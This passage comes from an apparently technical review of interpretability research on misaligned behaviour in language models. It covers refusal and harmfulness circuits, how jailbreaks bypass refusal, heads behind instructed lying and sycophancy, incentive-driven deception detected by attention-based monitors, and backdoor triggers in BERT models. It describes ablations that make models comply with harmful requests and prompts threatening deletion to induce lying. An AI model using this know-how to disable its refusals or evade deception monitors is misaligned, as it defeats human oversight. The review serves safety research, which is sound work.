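Luo and colleagues' own method, SKOP, removes only the parts of the vector that shift attention between focus tokens and the rest, and only in the fifth of heads where such shifts are largest. At the higher strength, the model steered with SKOP solved 70% of the arithmetic problems. Its power-seeking score was 2.43, compared with 2.50 under ordinary query steering and 1.15 without steering.

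The team also tested the two parts of the vector separately in those heads, this time steering toward truthfulness. The whole vector raised the truthfulness score by 8.4 points and lowered average accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks by 29.1 points. The part that SKOP keeps raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0, while the part it removes raised truthfulness by only 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by 18.4. Luo and colleagues think the useful part works by redistributing attention among the focus tokens, but they have not tested this directly.

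Researchers can therefore impose a tendency such as power-seeking through either attention routing or represented content. Where they insert the steering vector largely determines which one carries the tendency, so the results partly reflect their choice of method.

### Imposed behavior and unaided behavior

The frozen-attention experiment shows that a model can refuse without redirecting its attention once the refusal vector is present at every position. Without steering, the words that make a request harmful are at particular positions, and only attention heads can carry information from them to the final position, where the response begins. Steering adds the vector at that position directly, so the heads don't need to move the information there. Holding attention fixed could therefore affect steered refusal much less than ordinary refusal. A backdoored model also has to move information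 from its trigger to its response, and experiments that steer persona features may likewise understate the role of attention in unsteered behavior.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give direct evidence that steering can produce a model's usual answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They used prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. They then tried to restore the right answer by changing activations at the final position. Their reference was the effect of patching in activations from the unshuffled prompt at one layer and all later ones. A steering vector at one layer produced 54% of that effect in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model.

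But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the shuffled and unshuffled prompts. The vectors had very little effect when the team shortened them to a natural length. Patching in the natural activation at that layer alone produced less than 2% of the reference effect. The vectors had not recreated the state that the model reaches when it works out the task from the examples.

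In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to update a state after each move in a series, and found a small set of directions that held the current state. Editing those directions made the model apply the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases. A steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, though at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in those directions. Someone looking only at the answers might have concluded that both edits worked the same way.

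None of these tasks involves misaligned behavior. The point about length applies less to the refusal experiments, because Cheng and colleagues used their main vector, an average difference between real activations, at its original length. But they added it at every position, which is unnatural because harmful and harmless prompts may hardly differ at ordinary words such as "the".

A closer test of unaided behavior would use no steering vector. For refusal, it would run a harmful prompt with the attention patterns from a harmless prompt of the same layout. If the model still refused, the information behind the refusal must have traveled along paths that the heads also use on the harmless prompt. If it complied, the refusal depended on the heads attending to different positions when they process the harmful prompt.

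## Experiments that separate detecting a request from responding to it

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to represent the request as harmful. Or it may have represented the harm without this leading to a refusal, which would be a failure of policy routing. Researchers have found signs of both failures, but most of their experiments do not show whether attention routing is involved.

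### Similar detection, different answers

The four models in the March 2026 study of political censorship by Frank show how far responses can differ when detection is similar. The probe accuracies below are for topics left out of training. Human reviewers also labeled 32 Chinese-language answers from each model:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
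| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

An answer could receive several labels, so some rows add up to more than 100%. Two reviewers agreed perfectly on refusals and well on propaganda, but much less on evasion.

Ignorance does not explain all of these differences. GLM-Z1, another model from the maker of GLM-4, accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. However, the probes used different prompts from those that produced the labeled answers, so they do not show that a model detected the sensitivity of each question it evaded.

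Frank also removed the political-sensitivity direction from the residual stream. This ended refusals in Qwen3-8B, but 39% of the answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, had little effect on refusal. In a panel of other models, no answer described a wrong event, but the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. The direction affects Qwen's responses, but it also seems to carry facts about the topic. As with steering, editing the residual stream does not show whether the effect depends on attention routing.

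### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

In a chat model's prompt, a few formatting tokens separate the end of the user's request from the start of the response. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it accepted. They checked which cluster the model's mistakes, harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused, were closer to.

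When the model wrongly accepted harmful requests, their activations were closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those of accepted requests at the end of the prompt. When it wrongly refused harmless requests, their activations were closer to those of other harmless requests at the end of the request, and to those of refused requests at the end of the prompt. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming response at the end of the prompt.

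The difference between the clusters gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues reported in a conference talk that the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the team asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

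The correct answer here is "No", which models also use to refuse. A reader of the team's forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. That explanation fits the results, but it would make the direction a poor measure of whether a model has decided to refuse.

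Later work only partly supports the separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of such judgments in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, an apparent effect disappeared when the test used vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the final token of a request explained how strongly its activation pointed along the harmfulness direction. Researchers who do not balance final tokens could therefore mistake a difference in wording for a representation of harm.

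If harmfulness and refusal appear at different positions, attention heads must carry information between them. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that a model may stop refusing a request if they delete the formatting tokens after it, so heads at those tokens probably help to form the refusal. But when a model accepts a request that it represents as harmful, the clusters don't show whether those heads read from the wrong positions or read from the right ones and passed on something else.

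Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of a model's moral knowledge reaches its refusal decision. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, he swapped activations at the end of the prompt between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. He then limited the swap to 16 directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. The limited swap reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's internal signal for moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on the refusal signal. Swapping a single harmfulness direction instead reproduced 33% of the effect on the refusal signal.

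OLMo's refusals may thus depend on a narrow signal of harm and leave much of its moral knowledge unused. With so few pairs, the gap between judgment and refusal is uncertain, and OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. These results again concern policy routing, since the swaps replaced activations without separating attention patterns from values.

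### What the model still represents when refusal fails

Users can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rewording or disguising a request. On some of these prompts, Zhao and colleagues found a weak refusal signal but a strong harmfulness signal. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. In these cases, the model seems to have detected that the request was harmful without refusing it.

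Detection itself can also fail. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three types of bypass. The first weakened only the refusal signal, the second weakened the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and the third weakened both. The model complied in all three cases, so an active refusal signal does not guarantee a refusal.

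Signs of harmfulness returned once the model was writing its harmful response, though less strongly for the bypass that had weakened both signals. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it. By then, however, the model is also reading its own harmful text, which is probably easier to recognize than a disguised request. The team then trained two models so that both signals would rise together on harmful requests. This cut the average success rate of bypass attempts to less than a quarter of its original level, but the training also taught the models to write refusals, so the link between the signals may not explain all of the improvement.

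In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) scored each attention head by how far its output pointed toward refusal. They compared the scores on requests that a model refused with the scores on altered versions that it answered. In Llama 3 8B, the scores of 21 heads, mostly in early layers, fell on the altered versions, while those of 17 heads, mostly in middle layers, rose. When the team pushed the outputs of eight of the heads whose scores fell away from refusal, the model answered 95% of harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they made the same change to 21 random heads, it answered 4%.

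When a bypass succeeded, average activity in the middle layers stayed at about 72% of its normal level in Llama 3 and 56% in Llama 2. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that harmful features persist. But the averages include pushes away from refusal as well as toward it, and the team measured them along a refusal direction, which Zhao and colleagues distinguish from harmfulness. The team's detector, built from internal activations, provides stronger evidence. On one set of prompts, it scored 0.976 out of 1 at telling harmful from harmless requests in Gemma 2B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270. The model's activations therefore contained information about harm in many cases where it did not refuse.

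The team also calculated how much each token contributed to a head's score:

$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{v_k \cdot r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $A_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$, $v_k$ is its value vector, and $r$ is the refusal direction translated into that head's output. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from harmless prompts. The words of the original request contributed about equally to both groups of heads. The added text accounted for the difference between the groups, with a median contribution of about −1.5 in the early group and +1.5 in the middle group.

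The formula multiplies attention by content, so this result does not by itself show that the added text draws attention away from the request. Added text with a standardized value of −3 contributes −1.5 if it receives half of the head's attention, but so does text with a value of −6 that receives a quarter. The intervention on eight heads does not distinguish between attention and content either, because it changed the heads' outputs directly.

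### Gate and amplifier heads

Some components must link detecting a concept to responding to it. In the April 2026 follow-up, Frank searched for them in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs of prompts for each model. Each pair matched a politically sensitive or harmful prompt with an ordinary one of similar form.

Frank first measured how much each head's output directly favors refusal words over the start of an ordinary answer. He then weakened the detection direction inside single heads and measured whether this made the ordinary prompt's answer more likely on the sensitive prompt. For the most promising heads, he swapped the whole activation between the two prompts in both directions to test necessity and sufficiency. Finally, he removed one head's output and checked whether later heads still pushed toward refusal.

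In Qwen, head L17H17 had the strongest combined result among the ten heads that Frank swapped, yet it ranked only 292nd of 1,152 by its direct push toward refusal. Frank calls such a head a gate because it seems to start the process, and calls the later heads that strengthen the push amplifiers. The table gives the effect of swapping each model's gate, as a percentage of the usual gap between the two prompts in how likely the ordinary answer is:

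| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These effects are small. Qwen's effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 random versions of the data produced a combined score as high. But a head that accounts for about 1% of the gap cannot control the response alone. In a check on 20 pairs, removing the Qwen gate weakened later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for removing random heads at similar depths.

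To see whether any of this affects what a model writes, Frank changed groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and had human raters judge the responses without knowing which heads he had changed:

| Heads changed | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate, L13H7 | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

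The drop from 33 refusals to 8 is strong evidence that heads in several layers jointly control refusal in this model. The result for the gate is inconclusive because, with so few responses, the true change could be anything from a 15-point fall to an 8-point rise. In Gemma, changing all the selected heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30 by an automated count, although Gemma's gate had the largest necessity score of the three models.

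In another test, Frank disguised harmful requests so that Phi no longer refused them, then inserted the gate's activation from the plain version of each request. An automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 responses, up from none. Inserting the activations of up to ten heads had no such effect in Qwen, although Qwen had refused few of the plain prompts. So Phi's gate may be able to trigger refusal when the usual signal is missing, even if removing the gate alone makes little difference.

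Frank worked alone and funded the study himself, and it covers only political censorship and harmful requests. None of his interventions separates the effects of attention patterns from those of value vectors. The link between detecting a request and responding to it may also be spread across more components in other models. In OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 heads to account for 80% of the attention heads' contribution to the refusal decision, and MLPs supplied 38% of the total contribution.

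### Where these heads look

Frank reports one hint about the QK circuit. In Qwen, the gate attends mainly to the sensitive word on politically sensitive prompts, but to punctuation on ordinary prompts with the same grammar. This shift is consistent with attention routing helping to trigger refusal. However, the signal of political sensitivity forms in layers 15 and 16, just before the gate, so earlier content may cause the shift. Swapping only the gate's attention pattern between the two kinds of prompt would show whether the shift affects the response.

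The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting tokens and to tokens at particular positions. If they attend to the same tokens on both kinds of prompt, the change in their output must come from the values, which can carry what the gate and other components have written at those tokens. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal appears at the formatting tokens. Attention would then change early and content later, the reverse of the order in the persuasion circuit.

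Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, did alter attention and values separately. They flattened a head's attention by multiplying its query or key matrix by a number close to zero, so that it read every available position equally. In a separate test they shrank its value matrix in the same way. At position $i$, the two edits give these outputs:

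$$o_i^{\text{flat}} = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} W_O v_j \qquad\qquad o_i^{\text{small}} = \epsilon \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

For each harmful request, the team edited the attention head that most affected the model's output when changed. Flattening that head's attention raised the share of harmful requests answered from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 7B and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B. Flattening attention consistently weakened refusal more than shrinking the head's values did.

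This is the best evidence here that attention routing matters for refusal, but the comparison is uneven because shrinking the values nearly eliminates a head's output, whereas flattening its attention replaces that output with something new. Suppose a head normally attends only to one position, which pushes toward refusal with a strength of 1, and not to nine others, which each have a strength of −1. Shrinking its values lowers its output from 1 to about 0, but flattening its attention averages all ten positions and lowers the output to −0.8. The larger effect of flattening could therefore come partly from content that the head would not normally attend to. Neither edit reproduces what a head does when an unedited model answers a harmful request.

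## Interventions and measurements on heads in models that deceive

Removing a dozen attention heads can stop a model from lying when a user tells it to. Changing a few dozen heads can make a deceptive sentence less likely when nobody has asked the model to deceive. But nearly all of these experiments change whole heads, so they show which heads matter without showing whether attention routing or represented content is responsible.

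### Lying on instruction

A model that gives a false answer may not know the right one. To separate lying from ignorance, *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions with and without an instruction to lie. The hallucination rate is the chance of a wrong answer without the instruction, and the lying rate is the chance of one with it.

The team then searched for heads whose removal would stop the model from lying. They first zeroed the output of the head that reduced lying most on its own, then repeatedly chose the next head that reduced it most in combination with those already zeroed. They used questions that the model usually answered correctly by default but almost always answered falsely when told to lie. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the hallucination rate. In one longer test, the team asked for made-up facts about Jeff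 Bezos, and the model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads zeroed it described the founder of Amazon.

This is good evidence that instructed lying on short factual questions depends on a few heads, but those heads may not be specific to lying. A model that tells the truth after being told to lie has also stopped following an instruction, and the same heads may carry many kinds of instructions. Huan and colleagues tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while steering the model, and found that steering toward honesty lowered accuracy from 61.3% to between 59% and 60%. They did not run this test while removing heads, so the effect of removing the 12 heads on the model's other abilities is unknown.

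The team also blocked attention between particular positions. When the model is about to lie, its middle layers already favor false answers such as "Sydney" at the formatting tokens between the question and the response. The model lied less successfully when the team stopped these tokens from attending to the subject of the question around layer 10, or to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. Zeroing all attention output at the final position had a similar effect around layer 13, where the model seems to move information from the formatting tokens to the final position. Truthful answers depended much less on the formatting tokens.

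Information about the question and the instruction must therefore travel along these paths, but the heads' attention may be the same in honest and lying runs. Suppose a head always gives the instruction's main verb an attention weight of 0.6. If that verb is "lie" in one prompt and "explain" in another, only the values differ, yet blocking the path would still stop the lie. The MLPs are also involved, since zeroing them at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers also made the model tell the truth.

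Patching activations from an honest run gives similar results. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told a model to lie on true-false questions, which lowered its accuracy to 2%. Patching in activations from an honest run at five attention layers and the last 25 positions raised accuracy to 63%. They then left one head at a time out of the patch and found that only 46 heads, or 0.9% of the model's total, made any difference. *Representations in Motion* (2026) also patched heads one at a time and found the largest effects in layers 13 to 15 of its model. Both studies replaced complete head activations.

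Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for overlap between the heads involved in lying and those involved in sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In seven models, 25–74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for instructed lying. Pandey then zeroed 13 heads in Gemma 2 2B that ranked highly for both sycophancy and telling true statements from false ones. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70%. Zeroing the corresponding heads in Qwen3 8B had the opposite effect on sycophancy, lowering it by 61 percentage points.

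Pandey concludes that sycophancy is "a routing failure rather than a knowledge gap". This is a claim about policy routing, because it means the model detects the error and agrees anyway. Pandey ranked heads by how much their outputs changed, which could reflect either their attention or their values. Pandey also traced effects from one head to another, but did not separate those that arrived through queries, keys and values.

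### Finding the point of commitment

When a user tells a model to lie, the aim comes from the user. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied models that deceive because it helps them do well at a task. They built five environments in which the model knows something that another player does not:

| Environment | The model's incentive | What counts as deception |
|---|---|---|
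| Bluff | Get rid of all its cards first | Playing a card that doesn't match the rank it claims |
| Maze Guide | Keep an explorer in the maze for longer | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | Earn commission | Recommending the product that pays the most commission and is worst for the investor |
| Car Sales | Sell a used car at the current price | Concealing a known defect |
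| Offer Negotiation | Get higher pay from an employer | Claiming a better offer from elsewhere |

Labeling is reliable because the rules of each environment determine whether an action is deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions. But some labels fit the ordinary meaning of deception better than others. Bluffing is part of the card game, and Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a bad move in the maze may be an honest mistake. No prompt tells the model to deceive, but the car and job prompts list a deceptive action among the choices.

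The experiments used four models that write out their reasoning before they act: three models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. To find where the reasoning turns toward deception, Merrill and Srivastava used a method they call counterfactual localization. They kept the reasoning up to sentence $k$, had the model continue from there 50 times, and calculated the share of continuations that ended in deception:

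$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{\text{deceptive continuations after sentence } k}{50}$$

A sentence is a deceptive commitment point if it raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 0.3. For example, if 10 of the 50 continuations are deceptive without a sentence and 35 with it, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The threshold is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce such a jump at any one sentence. To save computing time, the researchers searched for the place where deception became more likely than not, then sampled more densely around the largest rise, rather than testing every sentence.

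In one card game, the model was still weighing tactics when it wrote that waiting longer might be beneficial. The likelihood of deception rose sharply with the next sentence, which began "Putting it all together". When human raters read excerpts that stopped just before such a commitment sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases. This rose to 78.7% when the excerpts included the sentence.

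Many deceptive responses have no commitment point. The share with at least one ranged from 58.2% in R1-Distill Qwen-7B to 16.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, so results about commitment points apply to only part of the deception in these environments, and only a small part in GPT-OSS-20B. In the other responses, deception may have been likely from the start or become likely gradually. Commitment points came, on average, 57–67% of the way through the reasoning.

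### Predicting commitment from attention

Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognize commitment points from the text or from the model's internal state at the end of a sentence. They trained each classifier on four environments and tested it on the fifth, so that it could not succeed by learning one task's vocabulary.

They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen commitment point higher than a randomly chosen other sentence. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier at 0.7 ranks 70% of such pairs correctly, but it would make a poor alarm because a response contains dozens of sentences and usually at most a few commitment points.

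The attention features describe where the last token of a sentence attends. The most useful ones compare the average attention per token in two stretches of text, such as the current sentence $X$ and the one before it, $Y$:

$$G = \frac{\bar{A}(X)}{\bar{A}(X) + \bar{A}(Y)}$$

If a 10-token sentence receives 0.3 of the attention and the 20-token sentence before it receives 0.2, the averages are 0.03 and 0.01, and $G$ is 0.75. Other features measure how concentrated the attention is and how much each quantity has changed since earlier sentences. The researchers summarized these numbers across the model's heads and layers. The table gives the AUROC of the main classifiers:

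| Model | Words in the current sentence | Raw activations | Attention | Attention and compressed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.544 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.491 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 |

The classifier does better with attention features than with raw activations in three of the four models. This does not show that deception is a matter of attention routing, because the attention features come from every layer, while the activations come only from the last one, where the model is about to choose its next token. Earlier layers may represent a decision more clearly. A fairer test would use activations from every layer too.

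The differences are also small. Attention leads by 0.028 in GPT-OSS and 0.015 in Qwen-7B, which could be due to chance given the standard errors. It leads clearly only in Qwen-14B, and raw activations lead about as clearly in Llama. When Merrill and Srivastava predicted commitment to honesty instead, attention did better in two models and slightly worse in the other two, although they write that it won in all four. Combining attention with activations gave the best result for deception in three models and came within 0.004 of the best in Llama, so each source seems to contain information that the classifier could not get from the other.

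Even if measurements favored attention by a wide margin, they would not show that attention causes deception. The shift in attention could result from the decision to deceive rather than produce it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how early researchers treated attention weights as explanations of a model's behavior, until critics showed that this assumption fails and that only interventions can establish a cause.

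The attention features may not be specific to deception, because the same kinds of feature also help predict commitment to an honest action. Sentences that announce a decision probably draw on the preceding reasoning in a similar way, whatever the decision is. A monitor using these features might therefore flag a car seller's decision to disclose an oil leak as readily as a decision to hide it.

### Patching heads at the commitment point

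Merrill and Srivastava also ran a causal test by patching heads. For each deceptive commitment point, they took an honest continuation of the same reasoning and used gradients to estimate how much patching in each head's activation from it would reduce the probability of the deceptive sentence. On a set of card games, they patched the top-ranked 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on heads, and chose the smallest group that reduced this probability by at least half. They then tested the same heads on new card games and in the other environments.

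| Model | Heads patched | Reduction in new card games | Reduction in other environments | Same number of random heads, other environments | Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences, other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
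| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

The percentages are reductions in the typical probability of each token, given the tokens before it. Halving this probability across a 15-token sentence makes the sentence about 33,000 times less likely. The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, and they also matter in environments that were not used to select them.

Patching in honest activations may make the target sentence less likely for reasons other than their honesty. Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also made it less likely, and in GPT-OSS the effect was almost as large. The measure tracks one exact sentence, so anything that pushes the model toward different words will lower it, even if those words are just as deceptive. A better control would patch in activations from another deceptive sentence that continues the same reasoning. If these suppressed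 the original sentence as much as the honest activations did, the heads would be carrying the wording rather than the decision to deceive.

Merrill and Srivastava measured deception directly in a steering experiment on Qwen-7B. They averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activations at the 32 selected heads, then added it to those heads while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. They started from ten points in each environment at which deception was likely. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, and it fell in every environment. The effect is modest, but the steering was brief and the model could return to deception afterward. This is better evidence that the heads influence the decision, though only for one model and a small number of cases.

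Neither experiment separates the QK circuit from the OV circuit, because both change the weighted sum $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which already combines a head's attention weights with its values. The design would, however, allow an unusually clean separate test. The honest and deceptive versions share all the reasoning before the commitment sentence. Later text cannot affect earlier positions in a transformer, so the values at those positions are identical. Let $p$ be the shared positions and let $s_H$ and $s_D$ be the positions in the honest and deceptive sentences up to $i$. The difference between the two activations is then

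$$z^H_i - z^D_i = \sum_{j \in p}\left(A^H_{ij} - A^D_{ij}\right)v_j \;+\; \left(\sum_{j \in s_H} A^H_{ij} v^H_j - \sum_{j \in s_D} A^D_{ij} v^D_j\right)$$

The sum over $p$ can differ from zero only if the head's attention has changed. Patching just this part would test whether the model deceives because it reads different parts of its own earlier reasoning. The part in brackets would still mix the effects of attention and values, since the two sentences contain different words. The words in the sentence also affect the head's query, so even a positive result would not show what had redirected the attention.

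A limited search of papers from 2026 found no study that patches attention patterns and values separately while a model deceives. In the closest study, Sun and colleagues traced a persuasion circuit, but the model was being misled.

### Steering a model toward deception

Adding a direction to the residual stream can also make a reasoning model lie. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied Alibaba's QwQ-32B. When prompts warned the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth, it lied in at least 60% of cases on every set of facts. To find the direction, the team compared activations on these prompts with activations on neutral ones and took the main direction along which the differences varied.

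They then added this vector in layers 39 to 55 while the model answered a prompt that contained no threat and let it choose whether to lie. The rate of lying rose from zero to 40%, and 8% of responses broke the required format. In one case the model's reasoning stated correctly that Nestlé is based in Switzerland, then treated the mention of lying as a hint and placed the company in Mexico. In some other cases the reasoning settled on the honest answer, but the model still gave the false one. The vector can therefore produce deception without removing the model's knowledge of the facts.

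The same kind of vector worked less well in role-playing tasks, where the model had to answer questions about its own hidden misconduct. Another model scored the answers for deception from 0 to 1. Steering toward honesty lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.59, and steering away from it raised the average to 0.83. Simply instructing the model to be honest gave an average of 0.53.

Wang and colleagues also used vectors of this kind to detect deception, with 89% accuracy. In the factual task, however, they tested the detector on prompts with and without a threat, so it may have partly detected the threat. That would make it much less useful for catching a model that lies for some other reason.

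These experiments support a role for represented content, but they do not rule out attention routing. As the algebra of refusal steering showed, adding the same vector at every position acts more through the values than through the keys, but it can still redirect attention. Wang and colleagues did not hold attention fixed, and they acknowledge that they did not identify the components that encode deception. Huan and colleagues' steering raised honest answers from 20% to 60% when they told Llama to lie, but it has the same limitation.

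### Features labeled as deception

If represented content carries deception, turning down the right features might prevent it. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using features with labels such as "deception and betrayal". These features come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few components. Another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it.

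The test was a social game based on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to opposing teams and one of them is a hidden leader. Each model received a made-up record of earlier rounds and learned that it was the leader. The other players then demanded to know which team it was on, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most of the features labeled as deception in Gemma stayed inactive during the lies, and only one, about secrecy, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying even with those features at their lowest setting. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas when they turned down features about bananas. The samples were small, and they call the findings preliminary.

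This failure may be due more to the labels than to an absence of relevant content. A feature that activates when a model reads a story about betrayal need not play a role when the model itself lies. In a second task, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared all the features on 149 prompts about insider trading. The overall patterns separated cases in which the model made the illegal trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, trading and quantities in structured data, so they may reflect how the model handled the trade rather than any intention to deceive.

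Choosing features by their effects gave a very different result. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a random string, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. They used transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a set of simpler features, and kept 112 features that changed the model's answer when steered. Turning down the ten most common of these made the model reveal the string in every case where it had previously withheld it.

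Keeping a secret on instruction is a weak example of deception, and the team selected the features partly for their ability to produce this result. The steering was also crude. Turning up the same features made the model withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but reveal the string in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. Still, the experiment shows that changing content in the MLPs can control whether a model discloses something it knows. The failure in the social game is therefore evidence against relying on feature labels, but not evidence that deception depends on attention routing.

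## Circuit studies of models with backdoors

Researchers studying a backdoor know the trigger, its position and the response it should produce, whereas with most deceptive behavior nobody knows in advance which words in a prompt will lead the model to mislead someone. They can also compare the model's behavior on nearly identical prompts with and without the trigger. This lets them test whether attention heads detect the trigger, carry its effect to the position where the response begins, or both. Several of the best-studied backdoors are harmless, such as a switch from English to French, which makes them easy to score but less like the behavior that worries developers.

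### Attention that concentrates on the trigger

Early work linked backdoors to attention. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined backdoored models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The models were versions of BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. In one example, adding the word "Entirely" to the start of a glowing review made the model classify it as negative.

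The team looked for heads in which most positions give their largest attention weight to the same token. In an ordinary review, that token might be "brilliant" or a punctuation mark. When the trigger was present, many of these heads attended to it instead. Across four datasets and three types of head, 74–93% of backdoored models had at least one head that shifted this way, compared with 0–28% of clean models. A detector that searched for suspicious words and then checked for this shift classified 94–97% of models correctly.

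Concentrated attention is therefore a useful sign of a backdoor, but it does not prove that attention causes the wrong answer. If a head moves an attention weight of 0.9 from a full stop to the trigger, but its OV circuit writes nothing from either token, its output does not change. Another head might always give a weight of 0.3 to the first word of a review. If the trigger is that first word, and its value along a direction that favors "negative" is 5 instead of an ordinary word's 0, the head's output along that direction rises by 1.5 without any change in its attention pattern.

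Lyu and colleagues tested causation by removing all the heads whose attention had shifted. Accuracy on reviews containing the trigger rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. The backdoor had worked on 97–100% of these reviews before the removal, so it must still have worked on roughly two thirds or more of them afterward. The team described the test as a way to confirm that the attention shift is "the main cause" of the behavior, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats this description. The gain in accuracy is too modest to support that claim.

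The removal also blocked everything the heads wrote, along with part of the signal that normally bypasses them, so even the gain in accuracy can't be credited to attention patterns alone. The team also estimated how much each attention weight contributed to the output, and the weights on the trigger dominated. But a weight can score highly only if the value at that position matters too.

### Single-word triggers and MLPs

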